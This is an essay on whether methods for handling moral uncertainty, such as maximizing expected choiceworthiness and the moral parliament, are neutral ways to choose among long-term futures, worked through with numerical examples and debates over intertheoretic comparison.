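# Are methods for handling moral uncertainty neutral ways to choose among futures?

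## What are moral uncertainty methods, and what would make one neutral?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or good that would remain even if someone knew all the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Suppose its members know exactly what the tax would do. It would make people alive now poorer and, by slowing climate change, make people in the future better off on balance. The members may still not know how to weigh one group against the other, and so not know what they ought to do. Catholic theologians fought over a related problem in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that a person must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive and would allow, for instance, an act whose supporting principle was at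 least as probable as the principle against it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) dates the sustained modern debate from a 2000 book by Ted Lockhart. The methods that came out of that debate are rules that take a person's degrees of belief in several moral positions and return a choice.

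Choices about the long-term future expose more moral disagreement than most choices do. Some people want as many happy lives as possible, some want fewer but excellent ones, and some put the preservation of nature or obedience to God ahead of both. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake, because people have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like. He would aim instead for "viatopia", a state of society in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, and people make the major decisions after careful reflection. This target is broad, but someone who thinks the right way of life is already known will see little value in keeping many futures open, and may see some harm in it.

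Political philosophy has similar cases, in which critics found contested values in a procedure that seemed neutral. John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose from an "original position", where they do not know their own place in society or their own idea of a good life. Some readers took this for a neutral standpoint. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, reports Thomas Nagel's reply that the device presupposes "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good, on which the most anyone can wish for is to follow their own path undisturbed. Another proposal is the public justification principle, which forbids governments to enforce any law that some reasonable person rejects. Its defenders have appealed to respect or to political community, but critics answer that reasonable people disagree about those values too, as Barrett and Schmidt (2024) recount in *Moral Uncertainty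 and Public Justification*. The principle's neutrality also depends on who counts as reasonable. If only people who already accept core liberal commitments count, the principle is neutral only among liberals.

A government that puts off the carbon tax until philosophers agree is choosing to have no tax in the meantime.

### The fallback

When no moral framework is generally accepted, one can treat the disagreement itself as evidence instead of looking for common ground. If equally intelligent and well-read people have thought about a moral question for as long as you have and disagree with you, there is a fair chance that they are right. MacAskill and colleagues add that ethics is hard and that people are overconfident. In the psychological research they cite, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and those who put their chance of error at one in a million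 were wrong 13% of the time. Nobody can check basic moral beliefs directly in this way, so applying these results to ethics is an extrapolation, though probably a safe one. This approach then treats disagreement between people as uncertainty within a single decision-maker, which may be a person or a government, though for a government it is hard to say whose beliefs should count.

Barrett and Schmidt explain why this approach might succeed where the search for neutral ground failed. A person can decide by a moral uncertainty rule without committing to any first-order theory, meaning a theory about what is right or just rather than about how to choose when in doubt. She may even be uncertain about the public justification principle. So the objection that the approach covertly assumes a contested moral view seems not to apply. They concede that a similar objection remains, since people can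 also be uncertain about which rule to use.

Other philosophers deny that moral uncertainty calls for any such rule. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold, with some differences, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about ordinary facts, not on her beliefs about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson argues that a person who consults her moral probabilities shows a kind of fetish for doing the right thing as such, when she should care about what makes acts right. Harman argues that if what a person ought to do depended on her moral beliefs, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, which she thinks it does not.

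The most direct reply is a case from MacAskill and colleagues. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds it plausible that it has some. Neither view gives her a reason to prefer the foie gras, and one gives her a reason to avoid it, so ordering it looks like a mistake even if animals do not matter. The case is persuasive, but it shows only that moral beliefs bear on choice when one option is better on some views and worse on none. It does not show which rule to follow when the views conflict, as they do over the far future.

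### A small example

Suppose a world assembly has to choose between two futures. In Garden, a small, stable population stays on Earth, lives extremely well and leaves most of the planet wild. In Expansion, people settle thousands of other worlds, and an enormous number of them lead lives that are no better than decent. These two futures are the *options*, the alternatives of which exactly one will come about. A continuation of today's world serves as a benchmark but is not an option.

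A *moral view* (or moral theory) is a systematic position on which options are better, worse, required or forbidden. The assembly takes three seriously. On the total view, a future is better the more well-being it contains altogether. On the average view, a future is better the more well-being it contains per person. On the stewardship view, human beings should live within the limits of the Earth. The assembly has some *credence* in each view, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. MacAskill and colleagues add that their approach doesn't require exact credences.

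| View | Credence | Today's world | Garden | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Stewardship | 0.2 | second | first | third |

The entries represent *choiceworthiness*, the overall strength of the reasons for an option on a given view. The bottom row shows only a ranking, because Stewardship is an *ordinal view*. On this view, Garden is better than Expansion, but there is no fact about how much better. The numbers 2, 3 and 1 would therefore represent Stewardship just as well as 2, 1,000 and 1.

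The total and average views carry more information. On the total view, the step from Garden to Expansion is ten times the step from today's world to Garden (100 against 10). That ratio is real, but the numbers used to express it are partly conventional, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. If we divide every entry in the top row by ten and add 5, the row becomes 5, 6 and 16, and the larger step is still ten times the smaller. A view of this kind is an *interval-scale view*, which fixes the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness but no zero point or unit. The table includes the benchmark because two options alone would give only one difference, with no second difference to compare it to.

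The table doesn't determine whether a difference of 10 on the total view is as large as a difference of 10 on the average view. A claim about the relative size of these differences is an *intertheoretic comparison*, and philosophers disagree about whether such claims make sense.

### The rules and what their proponents claim

Five methods come up often. Under My Favourite Theory, you follow the single view in which you have most credence. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, you choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the views, weighting each view by your credence in it. Variance voting does the same after rescaling every view's numbers to the same variance, a standard measure of how widely numbers spread. In a moral parliament, each view has imaginary delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and you do what they would decide after negotiating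 and voting. In bargaining methods, each view has an imaginary negotiator, and you look for a deal that is good for all of them compared with the disagreement point, which is the outcome each gets if the talks fail.

These rules can lead a person to different choices even when her moral beliefs stay the same. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, clams included, and 20% that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Under My Favourite Theory, she chooses the pie. Under a similar rule, she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, with a probability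 of 50%. The case has too few numbers to determine strictly what MEC recommends, but Newberry and Ord expect it to favour the curry, because on several of her views a great deal is at stake in avoiding meat. They expect the parliament to favour the curry too.

Proponents make different claims about fairness. Newberry and Ord write that the moral parliament is meant to work as a "value-neutral crucible" in which compromise and even consensus might emerge. Their main reason is that a view's number of delegates depends only on one's credence in it, so a view cannot gain more overall influence just because more situations are high-stakes according to it. They also admit that the proposal is more a family of methods than a single one, since it leaves open the voting procedure and how motions are set. The neutrality claim is therefore hard to assess until someone specifies these.

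In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a way to rescale the views that gives each "equal say", and they claim that equalizing variance does so most plausibly. They support this with two proofs that the method has desirable properties which all its rivals lack, but acknowledge that different starting assumptions would single out a different method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "equal" here means a say proportional to a view's probability, so that two views with the same credence have the same influence.

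MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC chiefly by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard advice is to maximize expected value. Suppose a doctor is unsure which of two diseases her patient has. Each disease has a drug that would cure it but would kill him if he has the other one. She should instead give a safer drug that almost cures either disease, even though she knows it isn't the best drug for the one he has. If moral uncertainty works the same way, a sensible person would follow MEC. But the analogy doesn't show whether MEC is also fair to the different moral views.

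### Neutral in procedure, neutral in effect

"Neutral" can mean several things. Gaus observes, in another essay titled *Liberal Neutrality*, that political philosophers regularly separate neutrality in the reasons for a policy from neutrality in its results. Patten distinguishes three possibilities. A state adopts a policy with certain intentions, and the policy has effects, so one can ask for neutrality in the intentions, the policy or the effects.

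Neutral intentions are not enough to make a policy neutral. Legislators might establish the majority's religion only because they think doing so will strengthen the authority of the state. They would have passed no judgement on whether the religion is true or valuable, but the state would still officially prefer one faith to the others. Patten therefore judges neutrality by the policy itself, which is neutral when it accommodates rival conceptions of the good equally. The same applies to rules for moral uncertainty. Nobody designed variance voting or the parliament to favour a moral view, but that is no evidence that they treat all views alike. One has to look at what each rule does with the credences and rankings it takes in.

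A method is procedurally neutral if it handles every view's inputs in the same way. To be neutral in effect, it would have to produce an outcome that is equally good by every view's standards, and no rule that reaches a decision can do that. If the assembly picks Garden, it gets the option ranked first by the average and stewardship views, but the total view ranks Garden below Expansion. If it picks Expansion, it gets the total view's first choice and the option the other two views rank below Garden. Drawing lots gives both options a chance beforehand, but only one future exists after the draw. A blend of the two might fall short by every view's standards, but calling the shortfalls equal would require the comparison between views that is in dispute. Refusing to choose also favors some views over others, because it leaves the world as it is, which is the worst outcome in the table for the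 total and average views and the middle one for stewardship.

Equal effects are a doubtful goal in any case. A view to which the assembly gives a credence of 0.01 need not do as well as one to which it gives 0.5. Equal say is an aim for the procedure, and proponents can reasonably ask critics to judge their rules by that aim.

What we should ask of a procedure depends on how it is justified. In Patten's example, the United States stays neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway only to keep Sweden's friendship, so it treats the two countries neutrally for a reason that is not itself neutral. He thinks liberal neutrality is similar because it rests on a particular value, a fair opportunity for people to determine their own lives. He never claimed that this value was neutral, so objections like Nagel's do not apply to his view. A defender of MEC or the parliament could likewise admit that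 the rule rests on a contestable value. But the rule could then no longer serve its original purpose as a fallback for people who reject that value.

### Five tests

The list of tests below was made for this comparison, but most of the tests are based on objections that philosophers have raised to particular rules. A rule could pass some and fail others, and there may be no rule that can pass them all.

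1. The influence of a view depends only on the credence in it. This needs careful reading, because most philosophers in the field also want a rule to respond to stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the intuition this way: an act with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong is better than one with a 49% chance of being a moral atrocity. A rule can honour that and still pass, provided that a view which gains weight where its stakes are high gives up weight elsewhere. Delegates in a parliament might do this by conceding the votes that matter less to them. A rule fails if a view can gain influence over all decisions taken together merely because its stakes are larger across the board.

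2. Splitting a view into variants changes nothing. My Favourite Theory fails at once. It selects Garden in the example, because the average view has the most credence. But there is more than one average view. One version averages over everyone who ever lives, another over the people alive at each time. Give each of them 0.25 and the favourite is now the total view, with 0.3, so the rule selects Expansion, although the assembly still has a credence of 0.7 in views that rank Garden higher. Newberry and Ord give a starker version, in which ten kinds of utilitarianism at 9% each lose to egoism at 10%. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have answered with an account of when two views count as one, namely when they could never disagree about what to do. That settles the counting, but it may leave a person following a "favourite" in which she has less than 1% credence.

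3. No arbitrary choice of scale matters. Leave stewardship aside for a moment and apply MEC to the numbers as they stand in the table. Expansion leads by 100 on the total view, which at a credence of 0.3 is worth 30. Garden leads by 8 on the average view, which at 0.5 is worth 4, and Expansion wins. Now write the total view as 5, 6 and 16, which represents it just as faithfully. Expansion's lead shrinks to 10, worth 3, and Garden wins. Unless something other than convention fixes the units, the outcome depends on how somebody happened to write the numbers down. Rescaling by variance removes this particular freedom, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it brings in another, since one must first decide how to weight the infinitely many possible options over which the variance is taken.

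4. Every view can enter in its own terms. Stewardship dropped out of the last calculation because it has no differences for MEC to average. Many serious moral views have the same difficulty. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, and those that violate it; it has no place for the thought that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Someone could supply the missing numbers, but then the view that takes part in the decision is no longer quite the one that people believe. MacAskill and colleagues respond by using different methods for views that carry different amounts of information, an approach they call "divide and conquer". That lets more views in. It also raises the question of whether an ordinal view and an interval-scale view with equal credence end up with equal influence.

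5. The rule does not favour one shape of outcome in advance. Newberry and Ord contend that MEC tends to select options that are excellent on one view and barely tolerable on another, and they count it in the parliament's favour that its delegates have reason to look for compromises. The tendency in MEC is not uniform. Barrett and Schmidt describe two views with equal credence and a law that is acceptable on both, while each alternative is great on one view and disastrous on the other, and there MEC would probably pick the acceptable law. Still, a built-in lean towards the middle needs as much defence as a lean towards the extremes. It is tempting to think that compromise is what fairness means, but on some views a half-measure is the worst result of all, as it would be for someone who thinks a wild planet is worth having only if it is wholly wild.

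## How does maximizing expected choiceworthiness pick a future, and which options does it favour?

MEC turns a choice among futures into a weighted average. With n views, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = p₁ × c₁(A) + p₂ × c₂(A) + … + pₙ × cₙ(A)

Here p₁ is the credence in the first view and c₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. The rule selects the option with the highest sum.

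MEC requires numbers from every view, so suppose the world assembly drops the stewardship view and has credence 0.4 in the total view and 0.6 in the average view. It also has a third option, Cluster, in which people settle a few dozen worlds and live fairly well on them. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can rescale each view's numbers so that the worse of Garden and Expansion scores 10 and the better scores 90. We can do this because each view's zero and unit are conventional. Treating a point on one view as equal to a point on the other is a further, contested assumption.

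| View | Credence | Garden | Cluster | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.4 | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Average | 0.6 | 90 | 55 | 10 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 58 | 55 | 42 |

MEC selects Garden. If the credence in the total view rises to 0.5, Cluster wins with 55 against 50 for each of the others. At 0.6, Expansion wins with 58.

### Why count both credence and stakes?

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend MEC for decisions in which every view gives magnitudes that can be compared across views. They object to rules based only on credence, using a concrete version of the choice between a 51% chance of a slight wrong and a 49% chance of a grave one. If someone leans slightly towards the view that causing harm is no worse than allowing it, My Favourite Theory would require them to seriously harm many people to spare another group a slightly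 greater harm, which MacAskill and Ord consider reckless.

In another of their cases, a doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she survives with 100. If they share it, each survives with 49. Susan has equal credence in two views, one on which a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and one on which it counts as much as a human's. Giving everything to Anne is worth 50 on both views. Giving everything to Charlotte is worth 0 on the first view and 100 on the second, an average of 50. Splitting the vial is worth 49 on the first and 98 on the second, an average of 73.5, so MEC favours the split even though neither view ranks it first. MacAskill and Ord conclude that a rule must be wrong if it always picks an option that some view ranks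 first.

Susan's case is strong evidence against My Favourite Theory but weaker evidence for MEC, because delegates in a moral parliament would probably also agree to split the vial, as would a cautious person who only wanted to avoid the worst mistakes.

The positive argument for MEC is the analogy with uncertainty about facts. We don't use one decision theory for biology and another for the weather, so MacAskill and Ord ask why morality should be an exception. They argue that we can assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary, because we can do so for mathematical claims, whose truths are also necessary. If you haven't worked out the thousandth digit of π, a bet that pays $10 if it is a 7 still seems worth $1 to you.

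They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes a being a person. If factual and moral doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before she could decide what to eat, which seems bizarre.

The analogy may even count against the idea that rival moral outlooks are owed a fair share of influence. When a doctor weighs two diagnoses, neither is owed any influence over the treatment. If very little depends on one of them, it should have very little influence. If moral views are like diagnoses, then it is not unfair for MEC to give little influence to a view with modest stakes.

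### What consistency requires

A second argument for weighted sums doesn't use the analogy. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how the preferences of a group relate to those of its members. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, a draft paper, apply it with moral views in place of the members. They make two assumptions:

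- Each view ranks lotteries over outcomes as well as outcomes, and so does the decision-maker. All these rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk. Any such ranking is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of some numerical scale.
- If every view ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the decision-maker does too. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

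It follows that the decision-maker's own scale, U, is a weighted sum of the views' scales:

U = k + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here k is a constant, u₁ is the first view's scale, and none of the weights w is negative.

MEC has this form, with credences as the weights. So does My Favourite Theory, which gives one view a weight of 1 and the rest 0. The theorem doesn't tie the weights to credences, so an assembly could have a credence of 0.49 in a view, give it no weight, and still be rational by the theorem's standard. Hänni and Popper point out that one can also present a weighted sum as a case of MEC by choosing suitable units for the views. In the assembly's example, tripling every number in the total view's row gives Expansion 114, Cluster 99 and Garden 66, although the credences haven't changed. Both versions satisfy the theorem. It therefore constrains the form of a rule but not how much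 each view counts, which is what a dispute about neutrality is mostly about.

The theorem does exclude rules whose weights change from one decision to the next, such as Nash bargaining, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the views' gains over the disagreement point. Take two views with equal credence and a disagreement point of zero. Suppose one option gives only the first view a gain of 1, and the other gives only the second view a gain of 1. Nash bargaining selects an even lottery between them, which maximizes a weighted sum of the gains if the views have equal weight. If the first view's possible gain is 2 instead, Nash bargaining still selects an even lottery, but this maximizes a weighted sum only if the second view has twice the weight of the first. Hänni and Popper count this shift in weights as irrational. Someone who wants each decision to be fair on its own terms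 might accept the shift and reject the axiom that Nash bargaining breaks.

### Straight lines and compromises

We can plot each future as a point, with its score on the total view on the horizontal axis and its score on the average view on the vertical axis. Garden is at (10, 90), Cluster at (55, 55) and Expansion at (90, 10). MEC treats two points as equally appropriate if they have the same weighted sum, and all the points with a given sum lie on a straight line. With credences of 0.4 in the total view and 0.6 in the average view, a loss of 3 points on the total view offsets a gain of 2 on the average view, whatever the starting scores. Different credences or units change the slope of these lines, but the lines stay straight.

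Newberry and Ord use this picture to explain why MEC has trouble with compromises. A line with the right slope, slid inwards from the far top right, touches the winning option first. If two options are each excellent on a different view and "barely conscionable" on the other, the line always reaches one of them before it reaches anything below the segment that joins them. In the example, the segment from Garden to Expansion passes through (50, 50). If Cluster scored 45 on both views, its weighted sum would be 45 whatever the weights, while the better of Garden and Expansion would always get at least 50, so no credences or choice of units would make Cluster win.

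A compromise above the segment wins only for some slopes. The next table gives the range for several versions of Cluster. Each weight combines a theory's credence with its unit, and the weights add up to 1.

| Cluster's score on both views | Weight on the total view at which Cluster wins |
|---|---|
| 45 | none |
| 55 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 60 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 70 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 80 | 0.125 to 0.875 |

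Newberry and Ord describe the range of weights that favours compromises as narrow. It is narrow for a compromise just above the segment, but at a score of 80 it covers three-quarters of all possible weights. Susan's split vial is one of these better compromises, since it keeps 98% of the best result on each view. In this symmetrical example, MEC rules out any compromise that loses more than half of the difference between the best and worst futures on each view.

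This is less clearly a fault than the picture suggests. Suppose Cluster scores 45 on both views and the assembly could also toss a coin between Garden and Expansion. If the numbers reflect how each view ranks lotteries, as they do in Harsanyi's theorem, the toss is worth 50 on each view, so both views rank it above Cluster. An assembly that still preferred Cluster to the toss would be going against every view it takes seriously. If it preferred the toss to Cluster, but Cluster to either future for certain, it would be choosing a gamble over something it likes better than either possible outcome. Supporters of compromise have to accept one of these results. I think the first is easier to defend, because the future picked by the toss will score only 10 on one of the views, and a person may reasonably care about that as well as about the odds beforehand.

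### Attitudes to risk across views

MEC's linearity also makes it neutral about moral risk. Garden does very well if the average view is true and badly if the total view is true, but MEC doesn't penalize that spread, as a more cautious rule would. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility theory starts from the worst possible result and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by an adjusted probability. A cautious person might square the probability. With the original table, Garden is then worth 10 plus 0.36 × 80, or 38.8, and Expansion is worth 10 plus 0.16 × 80, or 22.8. Cluster wins because it is worth 55 on either view, and it would still win with a score of 45.

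MacAskill and Ord have no objection to this. They mainly claim that the same attitude to risk is right for both moral and factual uncertainty, and they assume risk neutrality only to keep the discussion simple. A risk-averse person can therefore accept their analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty and still favour compromises more than MEC does.

The cautious rule, however, requires more information than MEC. Under MEC, adding 100 to every number in the average view's row doesn't change the ranking, because every option gains the same amount. Under the cautious rule, the same addition makes Expansion the winner, with about 97 against 91 for Cluster and 75 for Garden. To apply this rule, the assembly must know whether Garden is worse if the total view is true than if the average view is true, and a common unit doesn't settle that. The cautious rule also disadvantages views whose favoured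 futures score very low on other views.

Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, objects to more than the attitude to risk. He offers a counterexample to MEC and to a larger family of rules, and blames their failure on the assumption that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories. If he is right, switching to the cautious rule won't help, because it relies on even more of these comparisons. MacAskill and Ord reply that at least some such comparisons clearly make sense.

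Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on minimal definitions of a moral theory. MacAskill and Ord's restriction to comparable views offers some protection against this argument, but only to people who have no credence in non-comparable views. Côté also argues that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If so, his argument gives no reason to replace maximizing expected choiceworthiness with a moral parliament or variance voting.

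### Replacing choiceworthiness with desire

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) accepts the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty, which it calls the "Analogical View". But Makins thinks MEC is a bad way to apply it. He describes a lottery winner who could give her money to an effective malaria charity or to her family. On an impartial view, in which she has credence 0.4, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. On a view that stresses special obligations, in which she has credence 0.6, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. MEC favours the charity, which has an expected score of 424, compared with 40 for the family.

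Makins argues that three standard objections to MEC arise because it takes its numbers from moral theories, whereas decision theory ordinarily starts from what the agent wants. Some theories, such as the Ten Commandments, assign no numbers to options, and others use unrelated scales. An improbable theory can also assign numbers so large that they alone determine the choice, a problem called swamping.

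His remedy is to have the agent ask how much she desires each option, supposing a given theory is true. She multiplies each answer by her credence in the theory and adds up the results as before. Suppose the lottery winner's desires for the charity and the family are 60 and 40 if the impartial view is true, and 30 and 70 if the other view is true. The family now scores 58 and the charity 42. She can also answer the question for the Ten Commandments, and all her answers share a scale because they measure the strength of one person's desires. Richard Bradley has objected that comparing desires across different suppositions is confused. Makins replies with Bradley's own example of a person who finds a trip to the beach desirable if the day is sunny but not if it is rainy.

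The remedy doesn't eliminate swamping. An improbable view can still determine a person's choice if her desires are extreme enough, though Makins finds this less troubling when the extreme desires are her own. He also concedes that swamping returns if moral judgements necessarily provide overriding motivation.

Fairness is the larger difficulty for a choice among futures. On Makins's account, an agent can care about morality as little as she likes, and more about some moral views than others, without being irrational. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in the total view could give it almost no influence because she cares little about vast future populations. A world assembly would also have to decide whose desires to use, and its members' desires may differ as much as their moral views do.

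## Can the stakes of one moral view be measured against those of another?

MEC selected Garden for the world assembly only because a point on the total view counted for as much as a point on the average view. Neither view implies that equality, because an interval-scale view has no unit of its own. It determines only the relative sizes of steps between outcomes. The step from A to B is as large as the step from B to C when getting B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C.

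Rescaling one view has already changed MEC's choice between Garden and Expansion, and it can also change the choice when Cluster is included. In the next table, the credences are still 0.4 for the total view and 0.6 for the average view. Only the total view's numbers change, from their original values of 10 for Garden, 55 for Cluster and 90 for Expansion.

| Total view's numbers multiplied by | Garden | Cluster | Expansion |
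|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 55 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| 2 | 62 | 77 | 78 |

Each of the three futures ranks first once, although nobody in the assembly has changed a moral belief. Because MEC multiplies every number by a credence, doubling the total view's numbers has the same effect on the ranking as raising the credence in that view from 0.4 to about 0.57. MEC can't rank the futures without an *exchange rate*, the constant that converts one view's units into another's.

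### The case against comparison

Sceptics hold that there is never, or hardly ever, a correct exchange rate. Their most general argument assumes that a moral view is only a ranking of options and lotteries. If so, its unit is just a choice of notation, and it makes no sense to ask whether one view's unit is larger than another's. MacAskill and colleagues call this the "arbitrary unit" argument and credit it to Nissan-Rozen.

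In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If we treat a unit of total happiness on the total view as equal to a unit of average happiness on the average view, the policy gains 12 billion times as much on the total view as it loses on the average view. MEC (which Hedden calls MITE, for "maximize intertheoretic expectation") then favours the policy unless the decision-maker is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden thinks this result is crazy.

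We could multiply the average view's numbers by some large constant c. With equal credence in the two views, MEC would then favour halving average happiness whenever the new population exceeded 12 billion plus c. If c is 12 billion, the threshold is 24 billion people, and if c is 100 billion, it is 112 billion. Hedden objects that any such threshold is arbitrary, since neither view gives us a basis for setting it. He contrasts this with comparing two people's suffering. If both undergo the same painful operation, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, we have some reason to think that they suffer equally, but moral views have no shared biology on which to base such a comparison.

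Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman are sceptics too, and their rule, a version of My Favourite Theory, never needs an exchange rate.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show at most that some pairs of views are incomparable. Other pairs seem easy to compare. For example, two kinds of utilitarianism might agree completely about human beings, though only one counts animals. It seems natural to say that saving a human life matters equally on both. We also compare the moral opinions of different people, as when we say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination.

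A sceptic could answer that the remark about James and Jane is only about rank. James ranks extramarital sex as less wrong than lying, and Jane ranks it as more wrong than lying but less wrong than murder. MacAskill and colleagues respond that MEC would have nothing to average if it had only ranks, yet MEC-style reasoning seems sensible when someone is unsure whether animals have rights. That response will persuade only people who already find the reasoning sensible.

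Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues more modestly that there are often grounds for precise comparisons within a class of theories that share certain principles, and that apparent gaps between very different theories are no general argument against hedging, or weighing the reasons that several theories give. This is a good answer to sceptics who reject all comparison, but it is less help to an assembly choosing among futures, because some of the views it must compare are very different. The total and average views both concern well-being, but neither has much in common with stewardship.

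### Giving every view the same stakes

A *structural account* derives exchange rates from the pattern of each view's numbers, without regard to what the options are. Ted Lockhart proposed that in every decision the best available option should get the same score on every view, and so should the worst. He compared this principle to counting all votes equally however strongly the voters feel. The principle requires no information beyond the rankings, and it prevents any view from being assigned higher stakes than the rest. Other structural accounts equalize some other feature, such as the variance.

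However, some views do seem to have higher stakes. MacAskill and colleagues return to the two kinds of utilitarianism and suppose that, on the one that includes animals, an animal's life is worth half a human life. They compare three worlds:

| World | Humans only | Humans and animals | Humans and animals, after equalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
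| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

After equalizing, 100 human lives are worth a fifth as much on the view that includes animals as on the view that excludes them, even though the views differ only about animals. Anyone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter less than she had thought.

In the next case, Abel is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value. He is certain that if both do, a life of great achievement is worth 200 and a life of great pleasure 100. He can reasonably keep this ratio when he compares the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only achievement does. If he instead equalizes the two views' ranges of value, each life is worth 100 on the view that favours it, which conflicts with the ratio he was sure of. Beth is certain that pleasure and achievement can't be compared at all, but a structural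 account would still have her compare the two single-value views.

The example of a man who slowly becomes a nihilist supports the same point. He stops believing in the value of art, then in the value of other people's welfare, and finally in the value of his own happiness. He would naturally say that he has come to believe less and less is at stake. On a structural account, the stakes stay constant until the last step and then disappear.

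Lockhart's principle has odd results for large populations too. Hedden imagines that we could create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person here by about as much as a hangnail lowers someone's happiness. Lockhart's principle implies that this choice has exactly the same stakes on the average view as on the total view. Hedden sees no reason to believe that, although as a sceptic about such comparisons he also denies that more is at stake on the total view.

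These objections count against structural accounts if those accounts are meant to describe how moral views really compare. They are weaker against someone who equalizes the stakes because no real comparison is available. MacAskill and colleagues do this themselves when views are incomparable, but anyone who does this must defend equal stakes as a fair procedure.

### Starting from agreement

In a *common-ground account*, the unit of comparison is something that matters equally on both views. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli each suggested one. In Sepielli's version, if the ratio between two differences in choiceworthiness is the same on both views, each difference is also the same size on both views. He later abandoned this version because it leads to contradictions.

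MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the contradiction using a utilitarian and a prioritarian. A prioritarian thinks benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The prioritarian in their example measures the value of a life by the square root of its length in years.

Annie and Betty are both sixteen, and each will live nine more years if we save her. The utilitarian and the prioritarian agree that saving both rather than Annie alone adds as much value as saving Annie rather than nobody. On Sepielli's account, this shared ratio means that saving Annie matters equally on the two views. Saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units.

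Now suppose that Annie and Betty are both sixty-four and would again live nine more years. The utilitarian still values saving Annie at 9. The prioritarian values it at √73 − √64, or about 0.54. MacAskill and colleagues round this to 0.5 and get an exchange rate of 18. Without rounding, the rate is about 16.5. Both rates conflict with the earlier rate of 9, although neither moral view has changed.

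The choice between these rates can change which patient MEC favours saving. Suppose a doctor gives the two views equal credence and can save either a sixteen-year-old, who would live nine more years, or a sixty-four-year-old, who would live twelve more. The utilitarian favours the older patient by 3 units, while the prioritarian favours the younger one by about 0.28 prioritarian units. At a rate of 9, the prioritarian's preference converts to about 2.5 utilitarian units, so MEC favours the older patient. At 16.5, it converts to about 4.7, so MEC favours the younger one.

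The assembly's views have the same problem. Hedden points out that the average and total views agree about the relative value of worlds with one inhabitant, and of worlds with two equally happy inhabitants. A unit on the average view equals one unit on the total view if we match the units using the one-person worlds, but two if we use the two-person worlds. Matching them at a population of n makes one average unit equal n total units, so the assembly would have to choose a population size, and the right population size is part of what the two views disagree about.

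Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, develops what he calls content-based aggregation. He thinks how we compare moral theories should depend on their content, including the deeper claims that explain or justify their value judgements. If one theory values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge, we should assume, other things being equal, that the reasons to promote beauty are equally strong in both theories.

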